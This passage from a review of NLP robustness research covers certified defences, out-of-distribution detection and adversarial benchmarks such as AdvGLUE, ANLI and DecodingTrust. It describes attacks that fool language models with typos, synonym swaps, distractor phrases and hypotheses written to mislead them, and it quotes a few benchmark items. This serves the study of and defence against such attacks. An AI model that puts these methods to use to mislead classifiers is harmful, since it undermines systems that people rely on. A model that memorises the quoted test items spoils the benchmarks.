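In *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) show how this can happen even when the network is stable. They studied models that read one token at a time and update a fixed-size internal state. In their example, each update shrinks the state to 85% of its size and rotates it by 45 degrees. An upright box must be larger to contain a rotated one, so the interval grows by 20% at each step. If each input can vary by ε, the true state never moves more than about 4.7ε, but after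 50 steps the interval bound exceeds 20,000ε. Models such as Mamba avoid this growth because their updates do not rotate the state, although the bounds within each step can still be loose. Xie and Alanwar trained small models of a related type to over 80% accuracy, with certificates that hold however often a perturbed stretch of context repeats.

Voting is more practical for commercial models. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, certified GPT-3.5 through queries alone. Their program cuts the text down to its most important words, then makes 1,000 copies, hiding some words and filling the gaps with synonyms. It discards copies whose meaning differs from that of the largest group and counts GPT-3.5's answers on the rest as votes. On average, the certificates covered changes to 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG's News and 1.16 on the GSM8K math problems.

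These guarantees apply only to the shortened text, so an attacker who influences which words the first step keeps may escape them. The proof also assumes that hiding all the changed words makes the filled-in copies of the original and altered texts identical. But the program fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so a changed word can affect the copy even when hidden. In separate tests on the open model Vicuna, TextBugger still succeeded on 41.3% of SST-2 sentences against this defense, compared with 52.3% against RanMASK.

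Other work has widened the set of permitted changes. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) deletes random tokens instead of hiding them. Texts of different lengths can then produce the same shortened copy, so the certificate can cover insertions and deletions as well as substitutions. Long texts can lose more tokens and stay recognizable, so the deletion rate rises with length. Huang and colleagues report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase can amount to about five more edits, because a single substitution in a 200-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 already allows six million versions. *RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to models that rank search results.

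Adversarial training has also spread to newer kinds of model. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes the text half of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to resist character changes. It avoids word substitutions because they often alter the meaning. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) applies adversarial training to search models and to *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during its training. It combines several training methods and tests whether they also help against attacks they did not target.

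Defences often fail that check. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes adversarial training as effective against the types of attack used in training, and smoothness penalties as needing less computation but often being weaker against targeted attacks. Kumar and Mishra (2025), in *Robustness in Large Language Models*, likewise conclude that many remedies address specific weaknesses and are hard to generalize. Attackers who know how a defence works have repeatedly broken published defences that passed their original tests.

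## The 2020 finding that pretraining helps under natural shift

In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (2020), Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues studied natural shifts, such as the change from critics' film reviews to reviews by the public. They chose natural shifts because they thought adversarial examples often had little to do with real-world performance. They measured how much accuracy models keep on unfamiliar text and how well they detect that it is unfamiliar. BERT and its relatives did better than older models at both.

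### Seven datasets and thirteen models

To create a shift, Hendrycks and colleagues either paired two similar datasets or split one by its source or metadata. They trained each model on one dataset or subset, then tested it on new examples from that one and from the others.

| Data | Task | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 and IMDb | sentiment | short reviews by critics, full-length reviews by the public |
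| Yelp | sentiment | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese restaurants |
| Amazon | predicting one to five stars | five kinds of clothing, music, films |
| STS-B | rating how similar two sentences are | two sources of news, two of captions |
| MNLI | NLI | telephone calls, face-to-face speech, letters |
| ReCoRD | reading comprehension | CNN, Daily Mail |

The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Most of the other older models combined ready-made word2vec or GloVe word embeddings by averaging them, or with a convolutional network or an LSTM, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running memory. The pretrained models were BERT in two sizes, RoBERTa, ALBERT (a BERT variant with far fewer parameters), and DistilBERT (a small model trained to imitate BERT).

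### How far the scores fell

The table shows selected results. The STS-B figures are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the others are percent accuracy.

| Trained on → tested on | LSTM with word2vec | BERT-base | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B: image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| STS-B: headlines → other news | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
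| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| Yelp: American → Chinese | 88.0 → 87.2 | 90.8 → 91.0 | 93.0 → 90.8 |

The first row matches the paper's main example, in which an LSTM's score fell by "over 35%" while RoBERTa's rose slightly. The fall is actually 37.4 points, or about half of the LSTM's original score. RoBERTa handled this shift best of the four STS-B shifts. In the second row it lost 15.8 points, although the LSTM lost its entire score.

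Some of the other shifts were too mild to reveal much. Most models performed about the same across cuisines on Yelp, and later researchers objected that SST and IMDb are too alike to test a shift. On MNLI, BERT-base trained on telephone transcripts scored 81.4% on other telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face speech. BERT coped well, but the paper reports MNLI results only for pretrained models, so they don't show that pretraining was the reason. On Amazon, BERT transferred easily between men's and women's clothing but struggled when trained on baby clothes and tested on music.

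A drop can also mean that the second test is simply harder. On ReCoRD, an older model trained on CNN articles scored 39.0% on CNN and 29.7% on the Daily Mail. But the same model trained on the Daily Mail scored only 30.8% there, so training on the wrong newspaper accounts for only about one point of the nine-point drop. The same comparison supports the STS-B result. On video captions, an LSTM trained on video captions scored 85.9, which was 47.6 points more than one trained on image captions. For RoBERTa, the difference was 0.6 points.

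Larger models did not narrow the gap. Accuracy fell 5.3 points for BERT-large and 4.4 for BERT-base between SST-2 and IMDb, though BERT-large still classified slightly more IMDb reviews correctly. Larger versions of ALBERT did not narrow the gap either. RoBERTa lost only 2.8 points, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to its larger and more diverse pretraining data. That is plausible, but RoBERTa's developers also changed the training procedure.

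They also warn that *distillation*, the method used to make DistilBERT, can reduce robustness. DistilBERT's score dropped 10.2 points from CNN to the Daily Mail, while BERT-base's dropped 6.6. This evidence is thin, however, because the two models scored only 1.9 and 1.5 points below versions trained on the Daily Mail.

### Why would pretraining help?

Hendrycks and colleagues reject the explanation that pretrained models are just more accurate in general, and their IMDb results support them. The LSTM and BERT-base were within two points of each other on IMDb but 24 points apart on SST-2.

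They suggest that the amount and diversity of pretraining text may explain part of the difference, but point out that GloVe's embeddings came from about 840 billion tokens, while BERT learned from about 3 billion. So the amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though it could still matter among models that learn from text in the same way. GloVe learns one fixed list of numbers per word, and the network that combines those words into sentences is trained from scratch on the task's own data, whereas BERT has already learned to combine words before fine-tuning.

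The paper's last suggestion is that *self-supervised* training, in which the text itself supplies the correct answers, makes models more robust. The evidence it cites comes from image recognition. The benefit would have to come from a particular kind of self-supervision, since word2vec and GloVe don't use human labels either.

The experiment could not separate the effect of pretraining from that of BERT's design, because it had no model with the same design and no pretraining. Tu and colleagues included such a model in their study of shortcuts, and it scored no better than chance on HANS. That favours pretraining as the cause, at least on that test. Pretraining may help simply by making the test data less unfamiliar, since "out-of-distribution" here means unlike the fine-tuning data, not unlike the large and varied pretraining data.

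### Detecting unfamiliar text

When a model can't handle an input, it would help if it could at least raise an alarm. *OOD detection* gives each input an anomaly score and flags those above a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues used the model's own confidence. A classifier's last step, the softmax, turns its raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the anomaly score is the negative of the largest one:

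$$s(x) = -\max_y\, p(y\mid x).$$

A review that gets 98% for "positive" and 2% for "negative" looks familiar, while one that gets 55% and 45% looks suspicious.

They report the *false alarm rate at 95% recall* (FAR95), the share of familiar inputs that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose a sentiment classifier receives 100 film reviews and 20 news articles. To catch 19 of the 20 articles, the detector has to flag every input the classifier labels with 91% confidence or less. If 33 of the film reviews are flagged too, FAR95 is 33%. A detector that flagged inputs at random would have to flag 95% of everything, so its FAR95 would be 95%.

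A second measure, AUROC, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The table gives averages for models trained on SST-2 and tested on text from five other datasets, including newsgroup posts and sentences from translation data.

| Model | FAR95 (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
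|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 88.4% | 54.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 92.2% | 49.3% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 63.1% | 72.5% |
| DistilBERT | 42.5% | 83.1% |
| BERT-base | 33.0% | 88.1% |
| BERT-large | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| RoBERTa | 43.0% | 88.7% |

The older models were often more confident on unfamiliar text than on film reviews. On newsgroup posts, the bag-of-words model had a false alarm rate of 100%, compared with 35% for BERT-base. Pretraining helped, but a detector that flags a third of normal inputs would still be hard to use. RoBERTa, which usually performed best on unfamiliar text, had a worse false alarm rate than either BERT model.

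*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* criticizes tests like this one as unrealistic, because people rarely give a sentiment classifier text meant for another task. With more realistic shifts, confidence was a much weaker signal. A RoBERTa model trained on SST-2 had an AUROC of only 57.5% at telling Yelp reviews from film reviews. The weak signal did little harm in this case, because the model classified 94.4% of the Yelp reviews correctly and lower confidence was not warranted. The result on HANS is more worrying. A model trained on MNLI had an AUROC of 55.0% on that dataset, because the shortcuts that cause its errors also make it confident.

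The alternative is to measure how probable the text is. A GPT-2 language model fine-tuned on MNLI detected HANS almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 98.3%. But when the shift consisted of adding "and true is true" five times to each premise, its AUROC fell to 19.6%, far worse than chance, because language models assign high probability to repeated text. For news topics that the classifier had never seen, its confidence worked better than text probability, with an AUROC of 78.9% against 60.2%.

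### Detection with larger models

Later work moved away from using confidence to detect unfamiliar text. In *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report a finding that pretrained models detect very different text better without fine-tuning. They also argue that large models still need detection because the world keeps changing after their training data ends.

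Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They compared two ways to detect unfamiliar text, using either the model's confidence or the distance between an input's internal representation and those of familiar examples. With SST-2 as the familiar data and no fine-tuning, the 65-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 99.0% using distance and 77.6% using confidence. Telling apart requests within one domain, such as bank transfers and balance enquiries, was harder, and distance gave an AUROC of 89.1% for the smallest model and 95.6% for the largest.

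Another method compares a model with its own fine-tuned version. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) divide the probability that the original model gives a text by the probability that the fine-tuned one gives it. A high ratio means that fine-tuning did little to make the text more likely, so the text is probably unfamiliar. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the ratio perfectly separated familiar newsgroup posts from unfamiliar film reviews (SST-2). The original model's probability alone had an AUROC of 0.8%, meaning that it almost always ranked the reviews as more familiar than the posts. This is probably because a text's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so short reviews come out as more probable than long posts. Dividing one model's probability by the other's cancels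 much of this effect.

Models that write summaries or translations have no fixed set of classes, so they need other scores. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, give the example of a summarizer trained on BBC articles that often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". Earlier detectors averaged the representations of all the tokens, which can hide a few unusual ones. AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasize. When the threshold accepted 95% of familiar inputs, the share of unfamiliar inputs that slipped through fell from 27.84% to 4.67% for a summarizer, but only from 77.08% to 70.37% for translation. (This is the reverse of FAR95, which fixes the share of unfamiliar inputs caught and counts false alarms.)

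Some of the strong results may also be less impressive than they look. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested detectors that track how representations change inside recent models with up to 4 billion parameters. One detector had identified spam mostly by message length, so its AUROC fell from 91.9% to 53.0% when the spam and normal messages had similar lengths.

Distance scores can fail even when lengths match. On hate speech, a distance score had an AUROC of 44.4%, while a classifier trained with labels reached 64.4% using the same features. Saghir explains this by splitting a group's average squared distance from the familiar examples into the squared distance of the group's centre and the spread around that centre. Suppose the ordinary tweets have a centre 1 unit away and a spread of 9, for a total of 1² + 9 = 10. If the hateful tweets have a centre 2 units away but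 a spread of only 4, their total is 2² + 4 = 8. The detector then ranks most of the hateful tweets as more normal, even though their centre is further away. The same reversal occurred with toxic comments and ironic tweets, but there was no clear case of it in ten earlier evaluations on other data.

### Wrong labels in the training data

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) found pretrained models less robust to "noisy data". They trained ten of the same kinds of model on SST-2 and IMDb with some of the positive and negative labels flipped, then tested them on correctly labelled reviews. Their finding appears to contradict the 2020 result, but the noise was in the training labels, not the input text.

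| Model | No labels flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of word2vec embeddings | 80.8% | 80.5% | 51.2% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 86.3% | 82.9% | 49.1% |
| BERT-base | 91.4% | 80.4% | 50.0% |
| RoBERTa | 94.9% | 88.7% | 50.9% |

Mishra and colleagues rank models by how little their accuracy changes as the share of flipped labels changes. The simple sum of embeddings is the most robust by that measure, although RoBERTa was eight points more accurate with 30% of the labels flipped. The measure penalizes accurate models because labels carry no information when half of them are wrong, so every model falls to about 50% and those that started with the highest accuracy lose the most.

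BERT-base dropped below the LSTM at 30%, which is a weakness. But BERT-large scored 88.0% at that level, while the convolutional networks lost about 17 points, so neither group was consistently more robust. These results don't conflict with those of Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained on correct labels and changed the test text.

### GLUE-X

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) challenged the finding more directly in *GLUE-X*. They kept the GLUE training data for eight tasks and added 15 test sets from other sources, such as Amazon reviews for SST-2 and questions about news articles for QNLI. They evaluated 21 pretrained models, mostly by fine-tuning. On average, scores fell by 20.05% of their original value. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.18 to 74.62.

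To check whether the new tests were simply harder, the researchers gave people instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, then had them label 1,000 examples from each new one. People's average score also fell, from 87.10 to 80.14. So about half of ELECTRA-large's 14.6-point drop may reflect harder or differently labelled tests, though people and models may not find the same examples hard.

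The average also combines very different results across tasks. On unfamiliar sentiment data, ELECTRA-large scored 94.67%, above the human score of 92.36%. On CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, it scored 37.85, against 58.98 for people, on a scale where 0 is chance. Without CoLA, the average gap between people and ELECTRA-large would shrink from 5.5 points to 3.3. GLUE-X also includes HANS among its new sources, so it doesn't measure natural shift alone.

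Yang and colleagues agree with the 2020 paper that size is not the main factor. Performance on the new data fell by 18.57%, 18.47% and 16.98% for three sizes of T5, from smallest to largest, and differences between model designs were often bigger than these differences between sizes. But in most tasks, models that scored higher on the original data also scored higher on the new data, so general accuracy may explain more of the performance on new data than Hendrycks and colleagues allowed.

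GLUE-X tested only pretrained models, so it can't show whether pretraining helps. But its results show that the small performance drops reported in 2020 depended heavily on the choice of task. Both studies found that sentiment classifiers held up well, and four of the seven datasets that Hendrycks and colleagues used were sentiment datasets.

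## An adversarial version of the GLUE benchmark

GLUE-X took its test data from new sources. AdvGLUE, which Wang and colleagues released in 2021, consists mostly of GLUE sentences altered to mislead models. It gives every model the same altered texts, whereas earlier papers on defences each chose their own attacks. SMART's developers, for instance, mainly used adversarial examples written by people, while the developers of a rival method, InfoBERT, used TextFooler, so their results were hard to compare.

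### Making and filtering the examples

AdvGLUE covers five GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE) and draws on 14 attack methods:

| Kind of attack | Methods | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | TextBugger, TextFooler, BERT-Attack, SememePSO, CompAttack | introduce typos or replace words; CompAttack combines the other four kinds of change and uses gradients |
| Rephrasing | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | change the structure of a sentence |
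| Distractions | StressTest, CheckList | add "and true is true" or a random web address |
| Human-crafted examples | CheckList, StressTest, ANLI, AdvSQuAD | test negation, the order of events, numbers and other difficulties |

The word-changing and rephrasing attacks went through four steps:

1. **Attack.** A program ran each attack against three surrogate models that had been fine-tuned on GLUE: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The original texts came from GLUE's development sets.
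2. **Check transfer.** An example that fooled one surrogate stayed in only if it also fooled the other two.
3. **Limit the changes.** The program discarded examples in which a word-level attack had changed more than 15% of the words. For rephrased sentences it kept those that an automatic measure rated closest to the original.
4. **Ask people.** Five crowd workers labelled each remaining example. It stayed in if at least four agreed on a label and that label was the original one. To qualify, workers had to get 85% of a batch of 20 ordinary GLUE examples right.

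One SST-2 sentence begins "The primitive force of this film seems to bubble up". CompAttack changed "bubble" to "bybble", and the predictions of all three surrogate models switched from "positive" to "negative". The attack changed only one of the sentence's 18 words, or 5.6%, well under the limit. At least four of the five workers still labeled the sentence positive, and it entered the benchmark.

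Wang and colleagues did not apply these filters to distractions and human-crafted examples because they already considered those labels reliable. These two groups make up about 35% of the 4,978 test examples. The test set is hidden, so developers have to submit a model to get a score, but anyone can download a development set of 738 examples.

### Why so few examples survived

TextFooler fooled the surrogate models on 61.5% of the MNLI examples that they had answered correctly. Its success rate was 1.55% when counting only the examples that passed every filter. The paper's breakdown for word-level attacks shows that its figure of around 90% invalid examples overstates the problem. The percentages in the table are shares of the examples that had fooled a surrogate.

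| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Workers disagreed | Workers chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5 | 16.0 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 10.4 |
| QQP | 50.7 | 34.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| MNLI | 41.4 | 39.4 | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| QNLI | 63.6 | 18.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| RTE | 56.0 | 21.4 | 7.1 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| MNLI, TextFooler only | 43.2 | 45.9 | 6.4 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

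Most of the rejected examples were rejected for reasons unrelated to human judgement. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be valid, since it may expose a weakness that only BERT has. The limit on changed words is also a crude test of whether the meaning is preserved. In an 11-word sentence, it allows one replacement but not two, however good the synonyms are.

People saw only the examples that passed the first two filters. They rejected 53 to 71% of these, depending on the task, and 78% for TextFooler on MNLI. The rejected examples made up 10 to 14% of all the examples. The share of invalid examples before any filtering is unknown, but it is probably lower than the rejection rates among the examples people saw, because an edit that changes the meaning is more likely to change the answers of all three models and so pass the transfer check.

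Some of these rejections also reflect ordinary disagreement between people. On unaltered text, individual qualified workers were right 80.4% of the time on MNLI and 89.2% on SST-2. If their mistakes were independent, about a quarter of the unaltered examples in MNLI and 9% of those in SST-2 would also fail the four-out-of-five rule.

The filters also let some doubtful examples through. One QQP pair originally consisted of "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" and "Can I learn MMA at the age of 24?" An attack changed the first question to "You can learn MMA at 24?" The two questions now mean the same thing, but the benchmark keeps the old label, "not equivalent", and counts the answer "equivalent" as an error.

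### Scores of the first models

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned ten models on ordinary GLUE data and tested them on AdvGLUE. The GLUE column covers the same five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| BERT with SMART | 85.70 | 30.29 |
| ELECTRA-large | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa-large | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa with InfoBERT | 89.06 | 46.04 |
| RoBERTa with FreeLB | 92.28 | 50.47 |
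| RoBERTa with SMART | 92.62 | 53.71 |
| T5-large | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa-large | 92.67 | 60.86 |

ELECTRA had the best GLUE score but the second-worst AdvGLUE score of the six models without special training. DeBERTa did best on AdvGLUE, but it got only 22.8% of the ANLI examples right, compared with 74.9% of the examples with typos.

Training against small changes to the embeddings hardly helped. FreeLB raised RoBERTa's score by 0.26 points, and SMART raised it by 3.5 points but lowered BERT's by 3.4. SMART's gain for RoBERTa depended on RTE, a task with only 304 test examples, where accuracy rose from 45.4% to 70.4%. Without RTE, RoBERTa's average would have fallen from 51.4 to 49.5. Wang and colleagues describe both methods as particularly helpful for RoBERTa, but these results give little support for that.

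### Tests built from a model's mistakes

BERT-large scored below random guessing on all five tasks, and ELECTRA got only 23% right on RTE, where random guessing would get 50%. These scores are low largely because of how the examples were selected, so they don't mean that either model is worse than random guessing at understanding text.

Suppose a model classifies 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attacker finds fair alterations that make it misclassify 90 of those 900. The model would score 0% on a test made of those 90 altered reviews, although the attack worked on only 10% of the reviews it had classified correctly. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned with a different random seed, would make many of the same mistakes and might score 30%. On AdvGLUE, BERT-large and RoBERTa-large were roughly like this second copy, because they differ from the surrogates mainly in their random seeds.

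For the same reason, ELECTRA's fall from 93 to 42 is not an estimate of how often an attack would succeed. The attacks' success rates after filtering, which average 6.5% on SST-2 and 3.8% on MNLI, are a better estimate. They leave out valid examples that fooled only one or two of the surrogates, so they are probably too low.

ANLI, one of the sources of AdvGLUE's human-crafted examples, shows the selection effect more directly. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues gave crowd workers a passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and asked them to write a hypothesis that the model would misclassify. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try up to 5 times in the first round and 10 times in later ones. When the model erred, two other people checked the label, and a third settled any disagreement. For example, one passage explains that melee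 weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons. The hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat" contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it "entailment".

After each round, the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and had workers try to fool it. They built each test set only from confirmed model mistakes.

| Round | Model that workers tried to fool | Hypotheses that fooled it (confirmed) | That model's accuracy on the round's test | RoBERTa, trained on all rounds | XLNet, trained on all rounds |
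|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT-large | 18.3% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| 2 | RoBERTa models, trained on round 1 | 8.1% | 19.3% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| 3 | RoBERTa models, trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 8.6% | 20.4% | 44.4% | 48.3% |

Random guessing would score 33%. In round 3, workers who were paid to fool the model managed it with fewer than 9% of their hypotheses. On a test made from those successes, the same kind of model got about 80% wrong. (It didn't get everything wrong because workers faced a randomly chosen member of a group of models at each attempt.)

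The last two columns suggest that such a test also disadvantages the model used to build it. RoBERTa beat XLNet, a pretrained model with a different design, on round 1 and on MNLI, but XLNet did better on rounds 2 and 3, whose examples people had written to fool RoBERTa.

Critics raised the same concern about AdvGLUE, that a model could top the leaderboard just by making different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues reply that their transfer filter selects weaknesses that many models share, and point out that ELECTRA did even worse than RoBERTa. This shows that some weaknesses are shared, but not that the test is fair to RoBERTa. ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa only on MNLI and RTE. T5 had a lower GLUE score than RoBERTa but beat it on AdvGLUE by 6.6 points, which could mean T5 is more robust or only that it makes different mistakes.

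Tests of this kind can also go out of date quickly. Wang, Wang and Yang give the example of SWAG, a dataset that fooled most models when it came out in 2018 but that BERT soon "solved".

### ChatGPT's first robustness test

In February 2023 a separate team, Jindong Wang and colleagues, tested ChatGPT on AdvGLUE's public development set and on round 3 of ANLI. They gave it no worked examples. ChatGPT had no programming interface yet, which kept the tests small. The study's "attack success rates" are plain error rates, the only kind that can be calculated for ANLI because its examples have no unaltered originals. The table shows these rates in percent, with the number of examples in brackets.

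| Model | SST-2 (148) | QQP (78) | MNLI (121) | QNLI (148) | RTE (81) | ANLI (1,200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| GPT-J-6B | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| BLOOM | 48.7 | 59.0 | 73.6 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 66.5 |
| Flan-T5-L | 40.5 | 59.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 56.8 | 68.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 44.6 | 55.1 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 34.6 | 62.9 |
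| ChatGPT | 39.9 | 18.0 | 32.2 | 34.5 | 24.7 | 55.3 |

ChatGPT had the lowest error rate in every column, but many of the other models did very poorly. GPT-J-6B, with 6 billion parameters, and BLOOM, with 176 billion, have identical results on all six tests. On the four two-class tasks, their error rates are exactly what a model would get by always answering "positive", "equivalent" or "entailment", depending on the task. Their errors probably came from giving the same answer every time rather than from being misled by the alterations.

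The samples are also small, so narrow leads could be luck. On SST-2, ChatGPT made 59 errors, only one fewer than Flan-T5-L. Its leads on QQP, MNLI and RTE were much larger and are unlikely to be luck. On ANLI it got 44.7% right, about the same as the RoBERTa model that Nie and colleagues had trained on all three rounds, although ChatGPT had no such training as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows.

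To test ChatGPT on text it could not have seen in training, the study also used two datasets released in 2022: reviews from the shopping site Flipkart, and DDXPlus, a set of synthetic patient records from which the model has to pick a disease. The researchers took 331 reviews, each between 150 and 160 characters long, and 100 patient records. ChatGPT had an F1 score of 60.6 on Flipkart, the same as DeBERTa-large, which has 435 million parameters. On DDXPlus it scored 20.2, compared with 19.6 for text-davinci-003 and 4.0 for random guessing. With only 100 records, the gap between the two OpenAI models is too small to show that either is better.

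These results provide little evidence about robustness to natural shift. The study reports no scores on familiar reviews or records for comparison, so readers can't tell whether performance dropped. Jindong Wang and colleagues acknowledge that product reviews and medical diagnosis are common topics on the web, so ChatGPT may have trained on very similar text. DDXPlus may also be hard regardless of any shift, and ChatGPT tended to answer medical questions with suggestions and advice to see a doctor instead of naming one disease.

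### New attacks on chat models

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's full test set and on the matching unaltered texts. It also introduced AdvGLUE++, which uses five word-level attacks against the open chat models Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Model | Unaltered | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna | AdvGLUE++ from StableVicuna |
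|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-3.5 was much less accurate than the leaderboard's best model on ordinary text but slightly more accurate on AdvGLUE. Part of the reason may be that AdvGLUE's examples target BERT and RoBERTa, and most models on the leaderboard resemble those two more than GPT-3.5 does. GPT-4 also handled the word-level examples better (an error rate of about 20%) than the rephrased and distracting ones (about 32%). Warning the models that an adversary might have added typos or swapped synonyms made no significant difference.

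The lower scores on AdvGLUE++ seem to confirm that attacks transfer better between similar models, since Alpaca, whose examples lowered scores the most, had learned from text that GPT-3.5 produced. But the scores may also be lower because many labels in AdvGLUE++ are wrong. *DecodingTrust* describes how annotators checked AdvGLUE, but its main account of AdvGLUE++ mentions no such check. AdvGLUE's annotators rejected more than half of the word-level examples they saw.

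The QQP results also suggest that the attacks often changed the correct answer. GPT-4 got 92.2% right on AdvGLUE but only 23.1% on the AdvGLUE++ examples from Alpaca. If the altered questions had only confused GPT-4, it should have scored near 50%, since the task has two possible answers. The attacks may often have replaced an important word, so that two equivalent questions no longer meant the same thing. GPT-4 would then correctly answer "no" and be marked wrong. Selection could also account for some of the drop, but the examples were built to fool Alpaca, not GPT-4.

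Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, used AdvGLUE++, Flipkart and DDXPlus to test whether methods for improving one kind of robustness also improve the other. One of their two methods asks the model to rewrite an unfamiliar input to look more like familiar examples before answering. Its inventors designed it for natural shift, but it also raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on AdvGLUE++ from 44.1% to 51.7%. The relation between the two kinds of robustness was roughly neutral for that model, negative for a larger Llama 2 and positive for Mixtral. Each of these results comes from only a few combinations of method and dataset, so the differences between models may be noise.

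### Scores of newer models

*aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing platform that includes AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++, and *aiXamine* (2026) adds results for newer models. The platform's AdvGLUE test has 576 examples, the same number as in the parts of the public development set that the ChatGPT study used, so the two sets of results are roughly comparable. The table converts ChatGPT's error rates to accuracy. The last row shows how often a single crowd worker agreed with the majority on the filtered examples in AdvGLUE as a whole.

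| Model | MNLI | QNLI | QQP | RTE | SST-2 | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE++ average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (February 2023) | 67.8 | 65.5 | 82.1 | 75.3 | 60.1 | 70.2 | – |
| GPT-4o | 50.4 | 77.0 | 71.8 | 90.1 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 54.1 |
| Claude 4.5 | 53.7 | 82.4 | 67.9 | 88.9 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 51.1 |
| GPT-5 | 73.6 | 80.4 | 79.5 | 90.1 | 72.3 | 79.2 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 86.8 | 81.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 | 85.1 | 85.4 | 68.9 |
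| One crowd worker | 89 | 85 | 89 | 92 | 87 | 88 | – |

Gemini 3 scores within two to six points of a single crowd worker on every task. Some of its remaining errors are probably on examples with doubtful labels, like the pair of questions about learning MMA, so AdvGLUE can measure little further progress. The development set has also been public since 2021, and newer models may have been trained on it.

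The gaps between the other models are harder to interpret. GPT-4o scored 17 points lower on MNLI than the original ChatGPT, probably at least partly because the prompts differed. In *DecodingTrust*, GPT-3.5's accuracy on unaltered QQP questions ranged from 61% to 85% depending on the prompt alone. The platform also requires an exact word, such as "yes", "maybe" or "no", and a program extracts the label from the response. One small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0% on both SST-2 and RTE. Deniz and colleagues take results like this as a sign that such training weakens robustness, but the model more likely failed to answer in the required format, since even a badly misled model should get some two-way choices right.

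All these models still score low on AdvGLUE++, but this may be due more to flaws in the benchmark than to weaknesses in the models. GPT-4o, Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 all score between 45% and 53% on its RTE examples, compared with about 90% on AdvGLUE's. Models that differ widely elsewhere are unlikely to share the same weakness to the same degree, whereas wrong labels would lower all their scores equally.

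## Harder shifts and the arrival of large models

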